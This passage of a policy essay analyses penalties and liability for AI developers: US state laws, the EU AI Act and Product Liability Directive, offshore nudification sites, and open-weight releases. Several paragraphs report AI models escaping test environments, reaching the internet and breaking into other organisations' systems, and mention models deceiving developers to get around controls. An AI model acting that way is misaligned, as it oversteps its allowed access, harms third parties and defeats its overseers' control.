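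A violation can also help someone who sues the developer. New York's law gives victims no new right to sue, and only the attorney general can seek penalties under California's SB 53. But SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact, so an injured person can still bring an ordinary negligence claim and use the developer's failure to follow its own framework as evidence. A developer that publicly promised to take a precaution would struggle to argue that the precaution was unreasonable.

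This could matter far more than the fine. If the evidence made the developer one percentage point more likely to lose a $1 billion lawsuit, its expected damages would rise by $10 million. The victim would still have to prove causation, which would rarely be possible if the developer had done nothing worse than publish a document late. New York's law also preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

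California's law is weak on repeated violations. Its maximum penalty stays the same each time, while New York and Illinois triple theirs. Its penalty section also doesn't expressly authorize the attorney general to seek a court order making the developer comply.

### The allegation against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published its framework in May. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also promised to place the model in one of three tiers for each, which would determine the safeguards.

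OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It published no tiers for any of them.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks. It described the framework published in May as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements. The Midas Project counters that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control.

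The complaint is fairly weak for cyberattacks, because OpenAI did publish an equivalent rating, which placed Astra in the highest category, "critical". It is stronger for loss of control, because a whole assessment is missing and a different label can't explain that. OpenAI had also disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet, so the risk was hardly theoretical.

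A nonprofit's accusation can lead to a penalty only if California's attorney general takes the case to court. If a court found that OpenAI had broken the law, it would have to decide whether to count one violation, three (one per release) or twelve (one per missing tier). The table applies several penalty structures to the same facts.

| Maximum penalty | One violation | Three | Twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
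| California | $1m | $3m | $12m |
| New York and Illinois | $1m | $7m | $34m |
| RAISE Act as first passed | $10m | $70m | $340m |
| $1m a day, if each violation lasted 100 days | $100m | $300m | $1.2bn |

The figures for New York and Illinois hold only if a court treats the second and third failures in one lawsuit as "later" violations. A court might instead apply the higher rate only to developers penalised in an earlier lawsuit.

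Assigning twelve tiers would presumably have cost OpenAI much less than $12 million, so the low maximum fine alone doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't assign them. OpenAI may have thought that its framework didn't require separate tiers in each report, or that the state wouldn't enforce the law. A higher fine would do little to resolve a real disagreement over what OpenAI had promised in its framework. Requiring developers to list every promised assessment next to its result would help more, because a missing one would be obvious.

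### Proposals in Congress

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also charge up to $1 million for each violation of its reporting rules, but would count each day of a violation separately. A missing document could cost a developer $30 million after a month and $365 million after a year. Operating a frontier model without registering would cost a large developer another $10,000 a day. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general who opted in could seek these penalties.

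Daily penalties give a developer a continuing reason to correct a violation, an incentive California's law lacks if a court treats a missing document as a single violation. They work better for missing documents than for harmful outputs, because a developer can stop the penalties by publishing the document but can't build a filter that blocks every harmful output. However, a developer that discovered in December that it had left something out of a January report would already face more than $300 million in penalties, so it might say nothing. Congress could avoid this by starting the count when the developer discovers the mistake and giving it a few weeks to make the correction.

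The bill would also cover more companies and incidents. A large developer would need only $50 million of revenue over three years and $1 billion of spending on AI, so the definition would include a well-funded company with few sales so far. Any loss of control over a model would count as a critical safety incident. In California, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report that its models had escaped from a test environment. California separately covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

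The bill's strongest threat is that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company, if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $185 million a day. Suspending a model that produced half of that revenue would cost the company over $90 million a day, far more than the daily penalty.

A suspension would give the developer a strong reason to remove the danger quickly, because doing so could get the suspension lifted. But the Secretary could use this power only against an imminent catastrophe, so it wouldn't help when a developer failed to file a report. A mistaken order would also cut off every customer who relied on the model.

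Representative Lori Trahan has since proposed a revised FRONTIER Act, one of three major proposals before Congress. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in December 2026 that all three would let the government block dangerous models and that none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closer to making developers pay for harm, because it would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

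## European fines tied to turnover, and products withheld from Europe

The European Union caps many of its fines at a share of a company's turnover, so the maximum grows with the company. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, providers of general-purpose models (such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

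### How large a fine can be

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €0.3 million | €15 million | 150% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €60 billion | €1.8 billion | €1.8 billion | 3% |

The maximum fine is harshest, relative to size, for small developers. The smallest developer in the table could owe more than it earns in a year, though it probably couldn't pay. For the largest, the maximum is hundreds of times the $3 million that New York can impose for a repeated violation.

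Because the maximum fine depends on the previous year's turnover, it can rise sharply for companies that grow quickly. Anthropic expected revenue of at most $5 billion in 2025, which would limit a fine imposed in 2026 to about $150 million. A full year of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate would raise the limit to about $2 billion. A slow investigation could therefore expose a growing developer to a much larger fine for the same violation.

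A $2 billion maximum fine could change the decision of the hypothetical developer that gains $35 million by skipping a week of safety tests. The developer would wait for the tests if it thought the chance of a $2 billion fine was above 1.75%, or the chance of a $200 million fine was above 17.5%.

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a provider for breaching the Act's rules, refusing to give information or access to a model, giving misleading answers, or ignoring an order to correct a problem, but only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. In setting the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, whether the fine is proportionate, and any safety commitments the company has made, including those in the EU's codes of practice.

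The European system of fines is close to a negligence rule with a cap, so even a very large maximum fine shouldn't drive a careful developer out of Europe, provided it can tell what the Commission expects. The codes of practice help clarify this, but signing one doesn't fully protect a company from fines.

A fine based on worldwide turnover can be out of proportion to a company's business in Europe. Suppose that a developer has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion and makes a profit of €90 million a year in Europe. The maximum fine is €300 million, more than three years of that profit. If the developer thought it had a 40% chance of such a fine each year, however careful it was, its expected fines would be €120 million a year, and it would do better to leave. A developer with the same turnover that made €1 billion a year in Europe would stay.

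The AI Act has a higher maximum for banned practices, 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the bans have included AI systems that generate sexually explicit content without consent since 2 December 2026. Minnesota tried to stop much the same thing with a penalty for each use. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the European maximum is €700 million however many images its tool makes, while Minnesota's penalties would exceed that after roughly 1,500 uses.

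### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties of general-purpose model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026 (Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand documents, test models and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model in Europe, withdraw it or recall it. These powers apply wherever the provider has its headquarters (Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

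The Office began by sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes them as less simple than that. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and some developers of the most advanced models about security. The security questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside testers, and monitoring after release. A company that ignores a request gets another, and can be fined if it ignores that one too.

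By then, several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. An OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three organisations. In October, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the Office had sent requests to both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the documents the companies had volunteered did not satisfy the Office.

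The Commission has not yet fined a model provider under the Act. Formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could open as early as December, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can appeal a fine to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

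It is also uncertain whether the Act applies to these incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that a provider's duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, points out that the Act is a product law built around placing products on the market, and a model in testing may not be on the market yet. If the Act does not cover models at that stage, it would give a developer a reason to delay releasing a dangerous model while continuing to use it internally, where it could still escape.

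The AI Office's small staff limits the chance of a fine. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026)), about one for each company that received the copyright questions. The Office therefore depends heavily on what companies report. Soares notes that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software. The Office has opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a provider's model (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)), and both could raise the chance of detecting violations at little cost.

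An order to withdraw a model could matter more than the fine. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported in September that a Commission spokesman had publicly raised the possibility of recalls. Before ordering a withdrawal, the Commission can discuss the problem with the provider, and it can make the provider's own promises binding instead. But Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could respond to an order by saying it had already replaced the model. New models appear every few months, so an order naming only one might soon be irrelevant.

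### Apps that disappeared after the data protection law

The AI Act is too new to show how fines based on turnover affect the supply of products. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, has a longer record. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and to let people see and delete the data held about them. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

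In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR made about a third of the available apps leave, and that the number of new apps each quarter fell by about half. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the GDPR reduces consumer surplus, the value that users get from apps beyond what they pay, by about a third in the long run.

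The number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, so the loss was not limited to apps that few people wanted. The same summary reports that apps became less intrusive, which means the law did improve privacy. Because the estimate of lost consumer surplus doesn't include the value of that improvement, it can't show whether users were worse off overall.

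A response published by the University of Oxford (2022) argues that the study probably overestimates how many apps left because of the GDPR. The study has no control group, such as similar apps that the law didn't affect, and the response argues that other changes may explain the figures better. For example, Google required new apps to support a recent version of Android from August 2018, which could have kept some of them out of the store in the months after the GDPR took effect. The fall is large enough that the GDPR probably caused some of it, but "a third" is not a reliable estimate of the share of apps lost to a privacy law.

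Even if the GDPR did remove these apps, fines may not have been the main reason. Suppose an app earns €200 a year and needs two days of work, worth €400, to comply. Its developer would give it up even if compliant companies were never fined. A second app earns €2,000 a year and also needs €400 of work, but its developer sees a 1% chance each year of a €200,000 fine for an honest mistake. That is an expected fine of €2,000 a year, so the developer gives up this app too. A lower maximum fine would save the second app but not the first.

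The size of the maximum fine probably doesn't explain why most of the missing apps disappeared. The think tank ITIF (2022), summarising the study, blames higher operating costs and fewer ways to make money from apps, and doesn't mention fines. Many apps also disappeared before January 2019, when the French regulator fined Google €50 million, the first fine of that size. A hobbyist with €5,000 in the bank would have treated a maximum of €20 million much like one of €5,000, since either could take all their savings.

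Fines can also affect how much companies spend on compliance, though. A 1995 directive already required much of what the GDPR requires, but penalties in most countries were far weaker, so companies had less reason to spend money on those duties until the maximum fine rose. Comparing countries with the same duties and different maximum fines would better isolate the effect of fines, but no such comparison is available here because the GDPR changed both at once.

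Regulators have also stayed well below the maximum in their largest cases. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion under the GDPR for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The fine was about 1% of Meta's turnover in the previous year and roughly a quarter of the maximum. Meta had warned investors in 2022 that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe if it couldn't transfer the data. It never withdrew them, and two months after the fine, a new agreement between the EU and the United States gave companies a legal way to continue the transfers.

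### AI products that Europe got late or not at all

Several large companies have released AI products elsewhere and held them back in Europe.

| Product | Release elsewhere | The company's reason | Release in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, an assistant in Meta's apps | September 2023 | The Irish regulator had asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' posts | March 2025, with text chat only |
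| Llama models that also read images | September 2024 | Unpredictable European regulation | None by the end of 2025 |
| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice | September 2024 | Little public explanation | October 2024 |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones and iPads | October 2024 | Uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act | End of March 2025 |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | December 2024 | The need to comply with local rules | February 2025 |
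| Live Translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | Extra work required by the Digital Markets Act | December 2025 |

The list is short and probably biased toward companies that want weaker rules, since they have a reason to announce that a law delayed their products. It probably misses start-ups that avoid Europe, because they have no reason to tell anyone. As with medical implants, the list also omits products that nobody developed.

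Apple's case is the best test of the competing explanations. The Digital Markets Act is a competition law that makes the largest platforms work with rivals' products, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. It covered the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad, but not the Mac's. Europeans could use Apple Intelligence in American English on a Mac from October 2024, but not on an iPhone until five months later. The AI Act and the GDPR apply to Macs as well, so neither explains the difference, but the Digital Markets Act explains it well.

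The reason competition law had this effect is less clear. Apple may have feared a fine, although the €500 million the Commission fined it under the same law in April 2025, over its App Store rules, was less than 0.2% of its turnover. Or it may have needed time to work out what it had to share with rivals. Apple was also arguing with the Commission over those duties, and a missing feature could turn its customers against the law. It eventually released both products on the list while the law remained in force, so the law delayed them but didn't block them. The loss to most Europeans was also smaller than the dates suggest, because Apple Intelligence didn't support French, German, Italian or Spanish anywhere until the spring of 2025.

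Meta's reasons for withholding products from Europe concern data protection. It had planned to launch its assistant there in the summer of 2024, but said that without training on Europeans' public posts it could offer only a second-rate product. In March 2025 it launched the assistant anyway, using a model it said it hadn't trained on its European users' data. Meta evidently didn't need the data, which suggests that it had partly been trying to change the regulator's mind.

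The AI Act is also a poor explanation for Meta's decision to withhold some Llama models from Europe. Meta announced the decision in July 2024, more than a year before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, and it kept offering its text-only Llama models there, although the Act would cover those too. Uncertainty about training on photographs of Europeans is a better explanation. Meta may also have been bargaining over regulation, because in September 2024 it was behind an open letter in which companies and researchers called for clearer and more uniform European rules. No public evidence shows which motive mattered more.

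OpenAI's delays were brief and look more like legal reviews. At first it also withheld Sora from Britain and Switzerland, where the AI Act doesn't apply. Britain's data protection law is still very close to the GDPR, so data protection could explain why OpenAI treated the countries alike. A shortage of computing power may also have contributed, since demand forced OpenAI to pause new Sora registrations on launch day.

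None of these delays followed a fine for the delayed product. Legal uncertainty explains most of them reasonably well, and a large maximum fine makes that uncertainty more expensive. But Apple and Meta both complained publicly, which a company that wanted only to avoid a fine would have little reason to do. They may think complaining can change the rules. Help Net Security reports that the EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, though this doesn't show that withheld products influenced the decision.

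According to Cornelißen, the United States blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, and the episode is a warning to European developers not to depend on a single model. The block had nothing to do with European law, so models missing for reasons like this are not evidence against European fines.

Withholding products from Europe resembles Meta's decision to switch off camera filters in Illinois. But the EU has about 450 million people, so a company gives up far more by staying away than it would in Illinois or Minnesota. That probably explains why most of the delays lasted months and ended with a release.

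### Liability to victims from December 2026

The AI Act's fines go to public authorities, so an injured person needs another law to get compensation. Europe's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it imposes strict liability for defective products. EU countries must write it into their national laws.

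The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product, which American courts still dispute. This includes AI systems, whether they are installed or used over the internet. The directive exempts developers of free, open-source software supplied outside a business. A company that still controls its product after release can be liable for defects that appear later, including those caused by a harmful update or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update. A developer that runs its own model therefore has a reason to keep taking care after release.

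A victim doesn't have to prove negligence, but must still prove three things: that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. The directive helps with the proof in several ways:

- A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if it refuses.
- A court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury.
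- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely.

The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions. The presumptions could help a family like the Raines, who would otherwise have to explain how a language model produced a particular answer. But in the earlier example, where a careless design caused a third of the deaths, they wouldn't save a claim based only on statistics, because a one-in-three chance is not "likely".

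A breach of the AI Act might help a victim in court, just as breaking a promised safety framework could in California. Courts will have to decide which of the Act's duties count as the right kind of safety rule. A duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks seems more likely to qualify than a duty to summarise training data.

Developers can still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless a country has removed this defence. That could matter a great deal for AI, since developers often can't predict what a new model will do. Gori raises another defence with Soares, in which a manufacturer argues that it lost control of the product against its will. Gori asks whether a developer whose model escapes should be able to rely on that alone, or whether courts should examine what the developer did to prevent the escape. Examining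 precautions would bring negligence back into a strict liability rule, but it would also give developers a reason to secure their tests.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face couldn't use it against OpenAI. A person also couldn't claim if an AI agent wasted their money and caused no other loss. A woman depicted in a fake nude could claim for diagnosed depression, but not for the violation of her privacy and dignity.

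The 1985 directive let countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, as long as the cap was at least 70 million in the European currency unit of the time. Germany set its cap at €85 million. The revised directive removes this option. Suppose one flaw in a chatbot injures 1,000 Germans, and each has losses of €200,000. The developer would owe €85 million under the cap, or €85,000 per person, and €200 million without it.

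This matters especially for AI because millions of people can use identical copies of one model. The German cap would have removed the developer's reason to prevent further injuries once the total passed €85 million. Without a cap, liability can become very large, but it grows only with the harm. The economic model therefore predicts that it would lead to more care and fewer withdrawals than an equally large penalty charged for each output.

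Companies could still owe damages for old models under the old rules. A model released in November 2026 stays under the 1985 directive, even if it injures someone in 2028, unless the developer changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product. Developers update their chatbots so often that many may soon count as new products.

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, made courts presume that a developer's or operator's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of discrimination, purely financial losses or fake nudes must therefore rely mostly on the AI Act's regulators, data protection law and the liability rules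 of 27 countries. Developers have to predict how courts in each country will judge their precautions, which adds to the legal uncertainty that companies give as a reason for releasing products late.

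## Moving abroad or releasing open weights to escape penalties

Opponents of heavy penalties often warn that developers will respond by moving abroad or publishing their models' weights. A developer that moves abroad can keep running its model and charging for it, while one that publishes the weights lets anyone run the model and cannot undo the release.

### Why moving the office changes little

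Whether a law on AI harm applies mostly depends on where the users or victims are, not where the company is based. The EU's AI Act applies to an American company that offers its model there. Minnesota's nudification law, while it was in effect, let a woman in the state sue an Estonian company that had nudified her photograph. American courts also require the company to have some connection with the state, but a company that takes payments from people there will usually have one.

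If the hypothetical image developer moved from San Francisco to Singapore and kept its American customers, it would still owe $20,000 for each harmful image it made for them. It could avoid the penalty by blocking American users, but it could do that without moving.

Moving abroad helps a company only if it leaves no assets behind for a court to seize. Whoever won the case would then have to ask a court in the company's new country to enforce the judgment. Courts will often enforce a foreign award of damages, but they have traditionally refused to collect another government's penalties. A developer in Singapore would therefore be safer from a penalty won by Minnesota's attorney general than from damages awarded to a victim.

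Bringing a foreign company to court can be hard. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Smart Study Co., LTD v. Shenzhenshixindajixieyouxiangongsi* (2025) describes a lawsuit over counterfeit "Baby Shark" merchandise against dozens of businesses in China. The song's owner notified them by email. Most didn't respond and many lost by default, but two appeared in court to argue that notice by email was invalid.

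A large AI developer would have to give up a great deal to escape enforcement, because its customers, staff, data centres and investors are mostly in countries whose courts can reach it. A nudification website can rent its servers, hide its owners and take payment in cryptocurrency. Successful escapes are therefore most likely to be found among such sites, but they are weak evidence of what OpenAI or Google would do.

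### What happened to offshore nudification services

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 websites that make sexual images from uploaded photographs of real people. Together they averaged about 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, and some charged as little as $1 per image. Many belong to a smaller number of operators who share hosting and branding and spread their businesses across countries. Some sites display a familiar card checkout but route the payment through cryptocurrency, which makes it harder for card companies to cut them off.

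In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 of the most visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography. Fortune (2024) reported that the owners were based in Estonia, Serbia, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. One company, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and never to run such a site again (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025). That payment is a fifth of Minnesota's maximum penalty for a single unlawful use, and Briver could have earned it by selling 100,000 images at $1 each.

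Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that the city had managed to serve legal papers on eight defendants. Two of them had settled, and the city expected to win by default against at least three others. It was still trying to serve one more defendant a year and a half after the lawsuit began. Eleven sites had shut down, at least in California.

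The city got more from closing sites than from collecting money. It had help from some of the companies that register and manage web addresses, which can take a site offline even if nobody can find its owner. Closing a site costs the owner future sales but doesn't make them pay for past harm, and they can start again at a new address.

Ofcom (2025), the British communications regulator, also fined Itai Tech, one of the companies that Chiu expected to default. It fined the company £50,000 because its site lacked age checks and £5,000 because it hadn't answered questions. Itai Tech had blocked British users soon after the investigation began, and Ofcom took this into account in setting the fine. BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* reports that the company had also applied to remove itself from the British company register. It is unclear whether the company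 paid.

Ordinary pornography sites have responded in much the same way. The owner of Fapello blocked British users after Ofcom began enforcement, but Ofcom (2026) still fined it £630,000. Xgroovy added age checks and then blocked British users anyway, according to Ofcom. Age checks may drive away too many customers, since Pornhub told the BBC that its British visitors fell by 77% after it introduced them. These companies avoided the cost of complying by leaving a market, which did not require them to move an office.

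Australia has had somewhat more success. A British company withdrew three nudification services, which were getting about 100,000 visits a month from Australians, after a warning from the country's online safety regulator, eSafety. eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia* reports that the services later returned under new owners, with age checks. Three more services left after eSafety ordered one of them to add age checks within 14 days or face penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

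eSafety can also order search engines to stop listing a service, which doesn't depend on finding the owner or the owner's money. This may help explain why foreign companies complied, although searches accounted for only a quarter of visits to the ten largest sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue studied. Age checks also solve only part of the problem. They keep a 13-year-old from nudifying a classmate, but an adult can pass the check and nudify a colleague.

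A lawsuit may achieve little when an AI tool's operators are out of reach. A teenager in New Jersey sued over a fake nude that a classmate had made of her with ClothOff, an AI nudifier. According to Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court*, her complaint names a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and two people in Belarus, where it is hard even to serve them with papers. ClothOff says it blocks images of children and of people who haven't consented.

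Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports that ClothOff's main site had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Visits to ten leading nudification sites rose by 4% in six months. So enforcement hadn't visibly shrunk the market, though the market might have grown faster without it.

These cases show that operators abroad can avoid paying penalties, but not that they moved abroad to do so, since someone who runs a website from Minsk may already have lived there.

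### Do closed sites come back?

*Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) studied two waves of police seizures of websites that sell attacks meant to knock other websites offline. Many of the operators tried to return promptly and extended their customers' subscriptions to make up for the downtime. Of their new web addresses, 19 (76%) closely resembled the old ones, often with only the ending changed. By the second wave, the operators came back faster and relied less on American companies to register their addresses. This is fairly direct evidence that operators relocate to avoid enforcement, but they were moving a web address, which costs a few dollars, and they feared seizure more than a fine.

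*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined deepfake sharing after two events in spring 2025. The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest deepfake sites, shut down because a service provider had dropped it. The study followed three other sites for 48 weeks and used each site's sections for other kinds of pornography to estimate how many deepfake posts and requests there would have been without the two events. Actual posts and requests matched or exceeded the estimates on all three sites.

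Users apparently moved to other sites, but the total number of deepfakes posted may still have fallen, since the study doesn't account for those MrDeepfakes would have hosted. Better AI tools could also have increased deepfakes relative to other pornography during 2025, and on one site the rise began before either event. The Act didn't require platforms to remove images until 2026, so the study tests the effect of a warning more than that of a penalty. It also covers only forums where people share images, not the services that make them.

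### When the developer publishes the weights

Publishing weights can work better than moving abroad as a way to escape penalties, if the law penalises only whoever runs the service. Suppose the image developer could publish its model and still earn $5 million a year from consulting and related products. If it runs the service itself, its profit falls below $5 million once the penalty passes about $116,000 per harmful image. With a penalty just under that level, the developer keeps running the service, spends $15 million on care and makes about 258 harmful images. If the penalty then rises past that level, the developer publishes the weights instead. Users can then remove the filters, and if they make as many pictures as before, the number of harmful images returns to 1,000 or more, roughly four times as many as under the lower penalty.

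This happens only if the developer has no better option. If it could refuse to edit photographs of real people, as in the earlier version of the example, it would make $29 million a year and have no reason to publish anything. xAI chose this kind of restriction in Minnesota.

The result also reverses if the developer has to pay for what other people do with its weights. At $20,000 per image, 1,000 harmful images would cost it $20 million, four times what it would earn by publishing the weights. Whether penalties encourage open release therefore depends on how a law treats copies the developer no longer controls.

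Minnesota's ban applies to whoever "owns or controls" the tool. xAI owns and controls Grok. A company that publishes weights doesn't control the copies, but it might still own the model, since developers usually release weights under a licence instead of giving up their rights. The statute also mentions software and downloads, so it covers more than online services.

The developer could reply that weights are a file of numbers that does nothing without other software, and that it can't "allow" a use it has no power to prevent. It could also point to the exemption for tools that require a user's technical skill. That exemption may not apply, because the skill has to go into directing or shaping the picture. A person who spends a day installing a model and then uses a one-sentence prompt to undress someone in a picture hasn't obviously used that kind of skill.

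If courts accepted the developer's arguments, the statute would favour open release, because a developer could owe up to $500,000 for each unlawful use of its own service and nothing for the same use of a downloaded copy. The app maker who put the weights into a simple undressing tool would be liable instead. If courts rejected those arguments, publishing would be the most dangerous choice. A thousand unlawful downloads could cost the developer $500 million, and it couldn't prevent more. No court has decided the question, so a cautious developer would be unlikely to publish weights to escape this law.

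The EU's AI Act treats open releases more leniently, within limits. A company that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open licence doesn't have to prepare some of the technical documentation required of other providers, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, so the largest developers gain little by releasing weights openly. The Act also exempts many free and open AI systems from its other rules, but not from its bans, so a purpose-built nudification system is banned even if it is open.

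The revised Product Liability Directive exempts non-commercial open-source software. This would protect a student who shares a model, but perhaps not a company that publishes one to attract customers to its paid service. A business that builds free software into a product it sells is liable for the resulting defects. This rule is reasonable when the business can test and change the software, but it doesn't help someone harmed by a model that a hobbyist runs at home.

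California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, went furthest in holding the original developer responsible for copies. The June draft defined a "derivative model" to include modified and unmodified copies. Before training a model, a developer would have had to adopt safety rules that addressed the danger of derivatives. Its tests would have had to include outside experts trying to bring out hazardous abilities by training the model further.

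Under an earlier draft of SB 1047, anyone who retrained a model using more than 25% of the original computing power had made a new model, for which the original developer wasn't responsible. A later version replaced the percentage with a fixed amount. A copy retrained with less than 3 × 10^25 operations remained a derivative (Foley & Lardner, 2024). If the retraining exceeded both that amount and a cost threshold, the copy counted as a powerful model in its own right (Emerging Technology Observatory, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*).

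Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing power than the bill's limit of 3×10^25 operations. Someone who did it with 10^21 operations would have used one thirty-thousandth of the limit, and the original developer would still have been responsible for the modified copy. A developer can refuse to let anyone retrain its model this way only if it keeps the weights private, so the bill would have made open release riskier than running a service.

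The bill made one concession by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the copies of a model within their own custody or control. They would not have had to recall copies from other people's computers, which would be impossible anyway. According to San Francisco's complaint, quoted by KQED, earlier releases of open models "continue to circulate online" after developers add safeguards to new ones. A penalty can therefore change only a developer's future releases.

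The best argument for SB 1047's approach is that only the developer can make a model safer for everybody, and only before publishing it. The argument against it is Ramakrishnan's point about benefits that developers don't collect, which is especially strong when the developer gives the model away. Both arguments are sound, and which is stronger depends on how dangerous the model is. A law could reasonably hold developers responsible for copies of a model that helps people make biological weapons, but not for copies of a model that poses little danger.

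### Licensing the model to another company

A developer can also put some distance between itself and users, without making the weights public, by letting another company build an app on its model. In March 2026, three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI over sexual images that someone had made from their school photographs. According to Intelligibberish's *Tennessee Teens Sue xAI Over AI-Generated CSAM*, the perpetrator used a separate app that had licensed xAI's technology, not Grok itself. The teenagers allege that xAI licensed its model to app makers, often based abroad, so that someone else would bear the liability for a dangerous tool.

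The teenagers would have to prove that motive. Selling access to a model is an ordinary business, and xAI could have wanted the fees. But the arrangement the teenagers describe would make financial sense. Suppose an app earns $10 million a year and does $8 million of harm. An app maker that expected to pay for the harm could afford at most $2 million a year for a licence. An app maker beyond the reach of any court could afford up to $10 million, so the developer could charge it more.

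Tsoy finds that moving liability from customers to the provider changes only the price of access, but this assumes that customers actually pay for accidents. If they are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot be made to pay damages, no one bears the liability the law places on them, so making the provider liable adds an incentive to take care.

How much care the provider can take depends on where the model runs. If the app sends each request to xAI's servers, xAI can filter the pictures and cut the app off, much as it can with Grok's own users. If the app maker has its own copy of the model, xAI can do little beyond enforcing its contract. The New Jersey complaint against ClothOff alleges that several other nudification sites depend on ClothOff's service in the same way. If so, stopping one supplier could disable several sites at once, which is a practical reason to make suppliers liable.

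### Has liability changed where developers work or what they publish?

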